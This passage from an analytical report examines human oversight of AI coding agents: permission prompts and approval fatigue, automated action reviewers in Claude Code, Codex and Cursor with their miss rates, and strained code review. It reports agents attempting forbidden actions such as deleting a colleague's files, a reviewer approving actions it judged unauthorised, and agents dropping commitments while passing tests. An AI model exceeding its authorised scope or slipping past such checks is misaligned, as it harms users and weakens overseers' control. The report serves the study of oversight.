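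Independent records show a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. These developers were early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the tool's own repository. The logs omit some sessions in which the developer abandoned all of the agent's work.

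### Why turns stop early

The table gives the most common reasons in Anthropic's study, from samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interventions.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people intervened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
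| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of interventions clearly corrected or informed the agent. Someone who stops an agent because it is slow may be paying more attention to the time than to the code.

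Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people intervened, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In Baumann and colleagues' logs, people intervened in about 4.5% of turns and Claude Code asked in only about 3%. Part of the difference may arise because Baumann and colleagues seem to count uses of Claude Code's tool for structured questions, which would leave out questions that the agent types at the end of an ordinary reply. Anthropic acknowledges that a high rate of asking doesn't show that the questions were necessary.

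Most corrections come after the agent has finished. In the same logs, people responded to about 46% of turns with a correction, a rejection or a report that something was broken, ten times the rate of interventions. A model assigned these labels, and Baumann and colleagues warn against taking them at face value, but labelling errors could not easily explain so large a gap. Waiting for the agent to finish makes sense when a turn lasts 20 seconds, but much less when it lasts an hour and the mistake came in the first five minutes.

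### Do experienced users watch more closely?

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also intervened more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving every step and instead monitor the agent, intervening when it needs to be redirected. If so, they have a fairly efficient way to give close feedback, since they focus mainly on the turns that need it.

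The figures fit that reading, but they also fit several others. The simplest is that auto-approve removes another way to object. In Manual mode, a developer who dislikes a command can reject the prompt, but with auto-approve she has to stop the agent. Suppose a new user's turns contain two prompts each and she rejects 3% of prompts, the average for all users later in 2026. About 6% of her turns then include a rejection. If she switches to auto-approve, those rejections disappear, so even with a rise of four percentage points in interventions, she would be correcting the agent less often than before.

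Longer turns also give users more opportunities to intervene. In Anthropic's study of expertise, which covers about 400,000 sessions, each prompt led to about 5 actions when Claude rated the user a novice at the task and 12 when it rated her an expert. If every action is equally likely to prompt an intervention, a rate of 5% over 5 actions becomes 11.6% over 12, a larger rise than Anthropic observed. But knowing a task well isn't the same as having used the product for long, and part of the difference in actions comes from the kind of work experts do. After adjusting for the kind of work, the number of actions rises by about 9% for each step on the five-point expertise scale. Over four steps, that would raise the 5% rate to only about 7%.

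The experienced group is also unusual. The curves include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, including weekends. People who found the agent unreliable had probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

Users' later sessions also involved newer models and different work. Anthropic estimates that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% between October 2025 and April 2026. The autonomy study points out that harder tasks would need more human input. It also notes that Claude Code's settings at the time required new users to approve each action, so part of the shift towards auto-approve may come from people discovering the setting.

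Software can log these two rates directly, so they depend less on Claude's classification than a supporting result from the API does. In the API data, Claude found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper limits.

People may make many interventions without having watched the agent work. Baumann and colleagues found that in 14.7% of the turns that a person stopped, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan, although that step makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. These people were responding to a checkpoint that they would have seen even if they had ignored everything before it.

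OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the top 1% of the company's own daily users regularly generated more than 60 hours of Codex work a day, spread over parallel agents. Over an eight-hour day, that is seven or eight agents running at once. A user with that many agents may check on each one now and then but will miss most of what they do.

Among Anthropic's own staff, unlike among its experienced customers, interventions fell between August and December 2025, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Interventions could therefore fall because agents improve or rise because the work gets harder. The records show that experienced people still intervene, but not whether the people who auto-approve are the same ones who intervene, or whether they catch mistakes any earlier.

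A change in Claude Code's defaults allows a better test of whether interventions replace permission prompts. Since August 2026, most new users have started in auto mode. If interventions do replace prompts, these users should intervene more from the start than earlier newcomers did. Baumann and colleagues found that the rate of interventions stayed stable over time, but their records end in September, too soon to settle the question.

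### Prompts that people stop reading

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August the company put the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes such figures as a sign of approval fatigue, but attentive people would also approve most prompts if most commands were harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which does not get tired, approves about 99% of the actions it checks.

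An experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to a signal that keeps repeating without consequence, and resembles the complacency in the monitoring experiments. But testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for instance by clicking faster from the start.

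Requiring both a tester and auto mode to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for auto mode alone, because testers refused only 6 commands that auto mode allowed.

The testers worked on someone else's code in a study environment, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A developer who sees a command aimed at her own customer database would probably do better than 13.6%, though nobody has measured how much better. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constant confirmation, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for independent tests of Anthropic's wider safety claims.

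Frequent permission prompts also lead people to turn them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. About half of active command-line users had written a rule to pre-approve some shell commands, and many of these rules covered any Python script, which can do almost anything. Without automated review, an agent's actions would therefore often get no review.

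### The sandbox first and the person last

Claude Code's auto mode and the features that OpenAI and Cursor both call Auto-review handle an action in roughly the same order:

- Software lets the action run if it stays within fixed limits, such as a sandbox or a list of safe commands.
- Otherwise, a separate model reviews it against the user's request and the likely harm.
- If the reviewer refuses, it returns a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue.
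- If the agent can't find one, it asks the person.

OpenAI describes its version as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox limits stay the same, but a different reviewer handles requests to go beyond them.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reads, edits inside the project, narrowly pre-approved commands | Actions inside the sandbox | Pre-approved or sandboxed commands |
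| Reviewer's information | User's messages and the agent's tool calls | These, plus shortened tool results and read-only queries | The action in context, plus files it can open |
| When work stops for a person | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session, or if the agent asks | If the agent finds no safer path, or after repeated refusals | If the agent can't work around a refusal |

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the decision. The reviewer also doesn't see the results of earlier commands, so it can't tell, for example, whether an agent trying to cancel a job looked up the job's number or guessed it.

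The reviewer in auto mode works in two stages. A fast yes-or-no check flags anything doubtful, and the model then reasons at more length about only the flagged actions. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the fast check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of acceptable actions, while the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the full process missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the fast check alone.

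When dangerous actions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 actions in 100,000 are dangerous. At the published rates, the full process blocks 83 of them and about 400 acceptable ones, so only one block in six stops a dangerous action. With the fast check alone, it would be about one in ninety. If every block led to a permission prompt, developers would soon learn to dismiss those prompts too. If the refusal goes back to the agent first, a false alarm usually just leads to another attempt and uses some machine time.

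The limit of three refusals in a row should rarely stop a run by accident. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would happen less than once in ten million tries. In practice, a task that requires a forbidden action will produce several refusals in a row, which is when a person's decision is most useful.

### Ten thousand actions

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use of the system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions.

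| What happened | Actions | Share of the group above |
|---|---|---|
| Agent took an action | 10,000 | |
| Action needed to leave the sandbox and went to the reviewer | 720 | 7.2% |
| Reviewer refused | 7 | 1.0% |
| Agent stopped and asked the user | 3 | 43% |

Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 needed to leave it. The reviewer approved 713 of those and refused seven, and after four of the refusals the agent continued by a safer route. In manual mode, all 720 requests would have gone to the user, so the reviewer cut the number of interruptions from 720 to three. At ten seconds a prompt, that saves the user about two hours, not counting the time needed to return to other work.

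The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. If all seven refusals were right and the reviewer misses 9.7% of the actions it should refuse, as in OpenAI's tests on synthetic examples, less than one bad action got through on average. If it misses 93%, as Codex did in an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, 93 got through, though the user would see three questions in either case.

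Cursor reports its results in different units. Gomes and McPeak say in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, compared with 1% in OpenAI's snapshot, and that about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. Before the change, some of Cursor's business customers saw roughly 40% of actions blocked.

Comparing the 7% with OpenAI's three questions per 10,000 actions requires knowing how many actions a chat contains. If interruptions are spread evenly, the rates match at about 240 actions per chat. If Cursor's chats are closer to a typical Claude Code session, with four turns of ten actions each, Cursor interrupts people about six times as often per action. The higher rate could be due to a more cautious reviewer, a smaller sandbox or riskier work. OpenAI's figures come from its own staff, who have settings suited to their systems,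 while Cursor's come from all its users.

Gomes and McPeak also describe checking the reviewer itself by running the same case several times. If the case passed six times and failed four, they usually found that the written policy was unclear. A team could test its own rules this way before relying on them, and the test would take no developer's time while agents are working.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

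Cursor has published no miss or false-alarm rates alongside its interruption figures. The table gives the main figures for the other two products.

| Product and test | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, real actions at Anthropic | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code, synthetic data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not measured |
| Claude Code, commands from the tester study | 11% of 1,053 | Not measured |
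| Codex, OpenAI's own tests | 9.7% of synthetic cases | 0.9% of actions that users had approved |
| Claude Code, independent test | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Codex, independent test | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |

The 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. OpenAI calculated its 0.9% by counting every user-approved action as acceptable, which is doubtful if people approve by reflex.

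The independent figures are much worse. They come from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 128 operations tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old branches. Each task had a fixed set of things the agent was allowed to change. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include this limit. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves.

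Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of the forbidden actions and 37% of the permitted ones, a difference that could be due to chance. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions across three products, including Qwen Code, the rule forbidding the action appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A person unfamiliar with the project would have had the same difficulty. Anthropic's testers judged commands that were obviously dangerous, which is a different and easier problem for a model.

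Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to Alex and to one named component. They resubmitted the same recorded actions. On the 132 actions that had depended on unstated rules, the three products' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. False alarms also fell, to 2% or 3%. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the added statement, none attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the right state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

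Using a stronger reviewing model had much less effect. Codex missed 77 of its 84 forbidden actions with its usual reviewer and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict in the second stage, which the software treats as a refusal. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

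More information about the files and jobs didn't reduce misses overall until the reviewer was also given the rule. The fact that a file belongs to a colleague helps only if the reviewer has been told that colleagues' files are off limits. After Yang and colleagues stated the rule, adding the results of earlier commands reduced misses from 9% to 2% in a version of the review they ran on several models. Leaving those results out, as Anthropic does, has a measurable drawback for this kind of decision.

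Codex also approved some actions that it had identified as unauthorised. In one run with the added statements, it rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, and approved 16 of them, nearly always commenting that the action was small or reversible. Tang and colleagues' framework rules out this trade-off by applying the user's limits before weighing downsides.

The test exaggerates everyday error rates because its designers made the requests ambiguous on purpose. It also overstates the benefit of the added statements, because Yang and colleagues took them from the answer key. Each one was therefore complete and correct, which a busy developer's version might not be. Still, rules about ownership and environments seldom change between tasks, so a team can write them once in a standing policy, which takes far less attention than remembering them at each prompt.

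### What fewer prompts show about safety

A fall in prompts is evidence only that developers spend less attention on approvals, since a reviewer that approved everything would eliminate prompts too. To show that safety has not declined, a company has to compare how much harm gets through with and without the reviewer.

Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in each session that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions in auto mode, 2.4% did.

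This comparison leaves out how often each kind of session was flagged. Suppose the systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, which could happen because auto mode sessions tend to run longer. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode would lose its advantage. People may also choose manual approval for their riskiest work. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that a given developer would be safer if she switched to auto mode.

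A team can check its own reviewer by reading a random sample of approved actions. If someone reads 100 of the 713 approvals in OpenAI's snapshot and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate is probably below 3%, which still allows for about 20 bad approvals. Reading all 713 would take longer but would give the actual number for that batch. Nobody is waiting for the answer, so a person can read the approvals at a convenient time, without clicking through them out of habit to get back to work. Any harmful actions would be found too late to prevent, so irreversible actions still need a rule set in advance. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids an action applies in every mode, even the one that skips permission checks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

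None of these reviewers would likely catch the mistake in the restore ticket. The faulty edit changes a file inside the project, so Claude Code and Codex run it without review. A permission prompt probably would not have helped either, since the developer would have seen a harmless-looking change to one function. Her chance to notice the mistake comes when the agent asks how long to keep deleted documents or presents its plan. Anthropic's documentation confirms that Claude Code's structured questions still reach her in auto mode, but the agent has to decide to ask them.

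## Records of how finished code is reviewed

If the agent never asks how long to keep deleted documents and its plan doesn't mention it, the pull request review is the last planned chance for a person to notice the omission. The reviewer has to make sure that the change solves the right problem, works, leaves the rest of the software intact and fits the way the team builds things. Someone other than the agent should also understand the code well enough to repair it later. Automated tests help show that the code works and that nothing else broke, but they help little in judging whether the change was the right one.

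Developers who wrote a feature themselves could usually explain it to the reviewer, but a developer who submits an agent's work may not have read it, so the reviewer has to reconstruct the reasons behind it. Agents have made it much faster to write code, but not to check that a pull request addresses the right problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey at a large software company in which 56% of developers said they now put more effort into this check, and 15% disagreed.

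### More code than releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how far the extra code gets toward being shipped. It uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matches each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents.

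| Measure | Output after adopting all three, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work at the later stages, such as review. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for extra reviewing. If code and effort have equal weight (an assumption made here for illustration), the output of one stage is

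((code⁻³ + effort⁻³) ÷ 2)^(−1/3)

with everything measured relative to its starting level. If the amount of code rises to 2.5 times its old level and human effort stays the same, output rises by 23%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

Review probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The largest drop, from lines to commits, comes before any reviewer sees the code. A release can also contain ten changes or a hundred, so a team that releases once a month could ship twice as much without changing its number of releases.

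### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized business software firm through a similar change. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, using AI tools without spending limits. The analysis covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

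In the tenth month, pull requests per active developer at the company reached 44.3, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. He and colleagues credit each developer's own use of AI with a rise to about 1.5 times the earlier level, but can't tell how much of the remaining increase came from AI. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

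| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%, but total volume tripled. The number with comments therefore rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, roughly in line with growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals doubled. The number of pull requests without any human review rose about ninefold. Reviewers seem to have kept discussing code at their old rate and let most of the extra work through with an approval or no human review.

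Three comments a month looks like a limit on how much detailed reviewing people had time to do, even though people can read code carefully and approve it without comment, and an AI reviewer may already have raised the points they would have made.

Feedback also slowed for the changes that people discussed. The slowest tenth of these took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion before the increase, 114 hours at the peak in 2025 and about 73 hours in 2026. The same measure for all pull requests came closer to its earlier level, but only because more of them were completed without discussion. A team that tracks only the overall figure could wrongly conclude that its reviewers had caught up.

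### What reverts miss

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly at this company, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems fair, but a stable share still means more reverts when there are more pull requests. Heavy use of AI was associated with 1.4 times as many reverts per developer and 1.8 times as many pull requests.

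Teams also repair many faults with a new change instead of a revert. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than pull requests overall, but the researchers can't tell whether these fixes addressed old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. This is a coarse test because the researchers did not know which files each change touched.

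A revert also requires someone to notice a problem. On the restore ticket, the first document that should have disappeared is still there thirty days after release, outside a two-week window. The customer who deleted it thinks it is gone, so nobody complains or reverts the feature.

### Why a busy queue slows feedback

A simple queue shows how a small increase in work can cause a large delay. The numbers are an illustration and come from no study. Suppose changes arrive at random and reviewers can complete 10 a day on average, with review times that follow an exponential distribution. The mean time from submission to completed review, in days, is

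1 ÷ (10 − arrivals per day)

| Arrivals per day | Mean time to completion | Average number of open changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 10 or more | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

When arrivals rise from 8 to 9.5 a day, the work increases by 19% and the delay quadruples. If the company in He and colleagues' study had started with 5 arrivals a day and a capacity of 10, it would have ended with 15.5 arrivals and a capacity of 15. The backlog would then have grown until reviewers worked faster or skipped some changes.

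A two-day wait makes even an excellent review less useful. By the time a reviewer notices a bug, such as deleted documents that never expire, the agent may have built other features on the same code, and the developer has to remember what she asked for.

Teams are usually advised to make smaller changes. If the team splits every change in half and each half takes half as long to review, reviewers receive 16 a day and can complete 20, so the mean time falls from half a day to a quarter. But each review also takes some fixed time to open the change and work out its context. In this example, a review takes 48 minutes of an eight-hour day. If 5 of those minutes are fixed, splitting only reduces the mean time to 0.47 days. If 10 are fixed, it rises to 1.8 days. A busy team should therefore split changes where each part makes sense alone, so that the reviewer doesn't have to work out the same context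 twice.

A limit on open work stops authors from adding to a queue that is already long. With 9.5 arrivals a day and at most five open changes, the mean time a change stays open falls from 2 days to 0.29, but the team has to hold back about 15% of changes when they arrive. If that work waits as unstarted tickets, no other code depends on it, and the developer can spend the time reviewing.

Routing by risk sends only some changes to a human reviewer. If 1.5 of the 9.5 changes that arrive each day skip human review, the wait for the others drops from two days to half a day. The team only has to identify about one change in six as safe, which is much easier than finding every dangerous one.

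### Agent-written pull requests on GitHub

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by five agents in public projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). Maintainers merged 71% of them overall, 83% for Codex and 43% for GitHub Copilot, with Cursor, Claude Code and Devin in between. Codex wrote about two thirds of the sample, and without it the overall rate is 51%. These rates don't rank the agents by quality, because people use them for different work. Across all agents, maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements.

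Ehsani and colleagues also read 600 rejected pull requests to find out why they failed.

| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful human review | 228 |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 |
| Failed builds or automated tests | 99 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Incorrect implementation | 19 |
| Incomplete implementation | 15 |
| Other reasons | 35 |
| No longer accessible | 38 |

Reviewers rejected only 34 of the 600 because they judged the code incorrect or incomplete. Such errors may be rare, or people may seldom find them. Avoiding duplicates may be an easier way to save reviewers' attention, since software could check for existing work on the same problem before an agent starts.

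Other studies confirm that rejection is a poor measure of code quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) attributed 36% of 353 rejections to observable failures by the agent and could identify no reason for a third. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear explanation from a reviewer in 68% of its sample. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), the most common reasons for rejection were that the project had moved on or the change was too complex.

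Acceptance is also hard to interpret. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that received no discussion in Python projects, and found that maintainers merged them despite substantial increases in complexity and code quality problems. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) cites a study of Claude Code in which 45% of merged pull requests needed further changes before being merged.

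People appear to put less effort into reviewing agents' work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI-generated pull requests got no review, and that when there was a review, other agents usually did most of it. People often took part by telling an agent what to do next, which a count of human reviews can miss. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI developers' repositories, pull requests with signs of AI use were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a small number of very active people probably account for it. Comments per line of code fell for all pull requests, including those without signs of AI use.

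### Approvals rise with repeated exposure

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. It divides each person's reviews into ten equal groups in order of experience.

| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
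| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The median wait for a review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues think reviewers became habituated. Habituation may also explain why the testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands after many permission prompts.

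In both this study and a follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), approvals of agent-written code rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. This counts against the explanation that the agents got better, but only partly, because a reviewer's experience and the date rise together over a few months. Reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient, since approval of human-written code in the same repositories did not rise. The agents' changes did not get smaller either.

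The fall in comments does not by itself show that reviewers read less carefully. People write comments mainly when they want something changed, so more approvals would mean fewer comments even if everyone read as carefully as before. If approvals never included inline comments, the rise in approvals alone would lower the average from 1.01 to 0.81, almost the whole observed drop. Some approvals include comments, so the true contribution is smaller, but the data don't measure how much reading people did. Comments may also have fallen because reviewers learned to give agents better instructions.

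A team could test whether its experienced reviewers' approvals reflect justified trust by planting known faults, as suggested earlier for overnight runs. If those reviewers catch as many faults as new reviewers do, their trust is probably justified.

### How the Claude Code team reviews code

Anthropic's Claude Code team has reorganised review around the shortage of human time. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describe the process in a team where Claude writes about 90% of the code. A typical change goes through these layers:

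- Before the pull request, Claude runs the tests and other checks, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context, without the first agent's conversation.
- On every pull request, automated checks run on several platforms. Agents search for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate review covers security. Open findings from either review block the merge.
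- A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two. Some parts of the code always need a person.
- Before merging, the checks run again with the change applied to the latest version of the code.
- After merging, Anthropic's employees use the change first, and customers get it gradually. The author and an on-call engineer watch for trouble and can switch it off, fix it or revert it.

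The team's ownership rule is "You land it, you own it", so the person who merges a change remains responsible for it even if agents wrote and reviewed the code.

The team aims for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author. It measures human approvals and comments per pull request, and how long each pull request waits for a person. It also tracks reverts and incidents, because repairing damage can use up the time saved on review. From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%.

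This is a company's report on its own product, with no comparison group. If pull requests exactly doubled and the revert share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts rose by 20%. The team also fixes some faults with a further change instead of a revert, and doing so more often would lower the revert share without improving the code. But the design has a clear advantage over a single review at the end, because most faults are found before anyone has to read the change, and a gradual release limits how many customers the remaining faults reach.

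Few organisations seem to have comparable arrangements. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, in which 45% called review capacity their biggest bottleneck. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits from that finding.

| Question | Claude Code team | LeadDev respondents |
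|---|---|---|
| Which changes need a person? | A classifier and fixed rules decide | 68% say reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny |
| Does the team measure the results? | Reverts, incidents and human time | 24% track no review measures, and 22% track faults that reach production |
| Who is accountable? | Whoever merges the change | 48% say the person who requested it, 14% the person who approved it |

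In the survey, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging. But 58% said reviewers understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mainly check that the code runs and passes its tests. These answers may also overstate how much reviewing people do. In the company records that He and colleagues studied, reviewers commented on fewer than half of the changes even in the earlier, quieter period.

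### Whether an AI reviewer can replace a person

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The best evidence on how many bugs AI reviewers find comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026), which used 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contained a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had noticed half of these bugs before the merge and missed the other half.

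The best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. Each review took about ten minutes and cost about $3 on average. Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older, scored 47.7%, and newer models have appeared since. People scored 50% because Yang and colleagues chose half of the cases from bugs that people had caught, so the results for each half are more informative. The Opus 5 reviewer found 80% of the bugs that people had caught and 64% of those they had missed.

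People and the AI reviewer together would have found 82% of the known bugs. At these rates, the AI reviewer alone finds more known bugs than people alone only if the people catch fewer than about 76% of them. The test doesn't include bugs that nobody has discovered yet.

The AI reviewers were better than people at finding severe bugs but worse at finding problems that make code hard to maintain. They did worse on large changes, which is another reason to keep changes small. Their performance also fell by up to 25.5% on two large company repositories, where only 23% of the bugs were visible in the change itself, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Much of the knowledge missing from the change was about the project, as with the thirty-day promise.

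AI review hasn't clearly reduced the burden on human reviewers. Newman and colleagues did not find that developers who used AI for review had less difficulty keeping up, although 68% of those developers said it made their own reviews faster. Overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to use AI, which would hide a benefit.

An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code, and its review helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the agent's. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer from the same model family lacks this independence, particularly when neither has a written specification, because the reviewer then has nothing outside the code to check it against.

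The available measurements suggest that models' mistakes and review findings overlap substantially but not completely. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites earlier research on one leaderboard, where two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In the paper's own data, two reviews by the same model shared 52% of their combined findings. If each review found the same number, the second added about 31% to the first, though not every new finding is a real fault.

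When an AI reviews an agent's pull request on GitHub, the reviewer and the agent usually come from the same product. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 248,641 pull requests that an agent wrote and an AI reviewed, 8.8% of the agents' pull requests in their data. The same product did both in 208,145 of them. A product can use several models, so the model that reviewed the code may not be the one that wrote it. The study didn't measure whether the reviews were correct.

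### Passing tests and meeting intent

Most faults that reach a reviewer have already passed the automated tests. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested AI reviewers on 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but 55 proved wrong on closer examination, based mainly on stronger tests. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at three levels of effort and could run the code.

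| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

More effort helped, but even at the best setting the reviewers accepted 45% of the wrong changes. Across all settings, they rejected about 9% of the correct ones. Suppose one in six changes that pass their tests is wrong, the rate Shen and colleagues derive from other agents' work on Django. If the reviewer used the best setting and rejected 9% of correct changes, about 9% of the changes it accepted would still be wrong. That roughly halves the share of wrong changes, which is worthwhile for a few cents a review but not enough for a change that nobody else will check. Two of the researchers work on a product that uses AI review as a gate, so they had little reason to make it look weak.

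The disputed cases are the most relevant to the restore ticket. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stronger test may have checked for something the original request didn't require. Those tests came from the fix that Django's maintainers eventually adopted, so some "wrong" changes may have been reasonable answers to an incomplete request. Even a careful reviewer couldn't tell which answer the maintainers preferred if neither the request nor the code contained it.

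A human reviewer has the same problem if she doesn't know about the company's promise, and a silent approval from someone who does know is no better. In the Waypoint experiment, agents even dropped a few commitments from accepted plans while passing every test for the ticket. A team can also ask for each pull request to include a short statement of what the change does in cases the ticket doesn't mention. For the restore feature, that would include what happens to a document that nobody restores.

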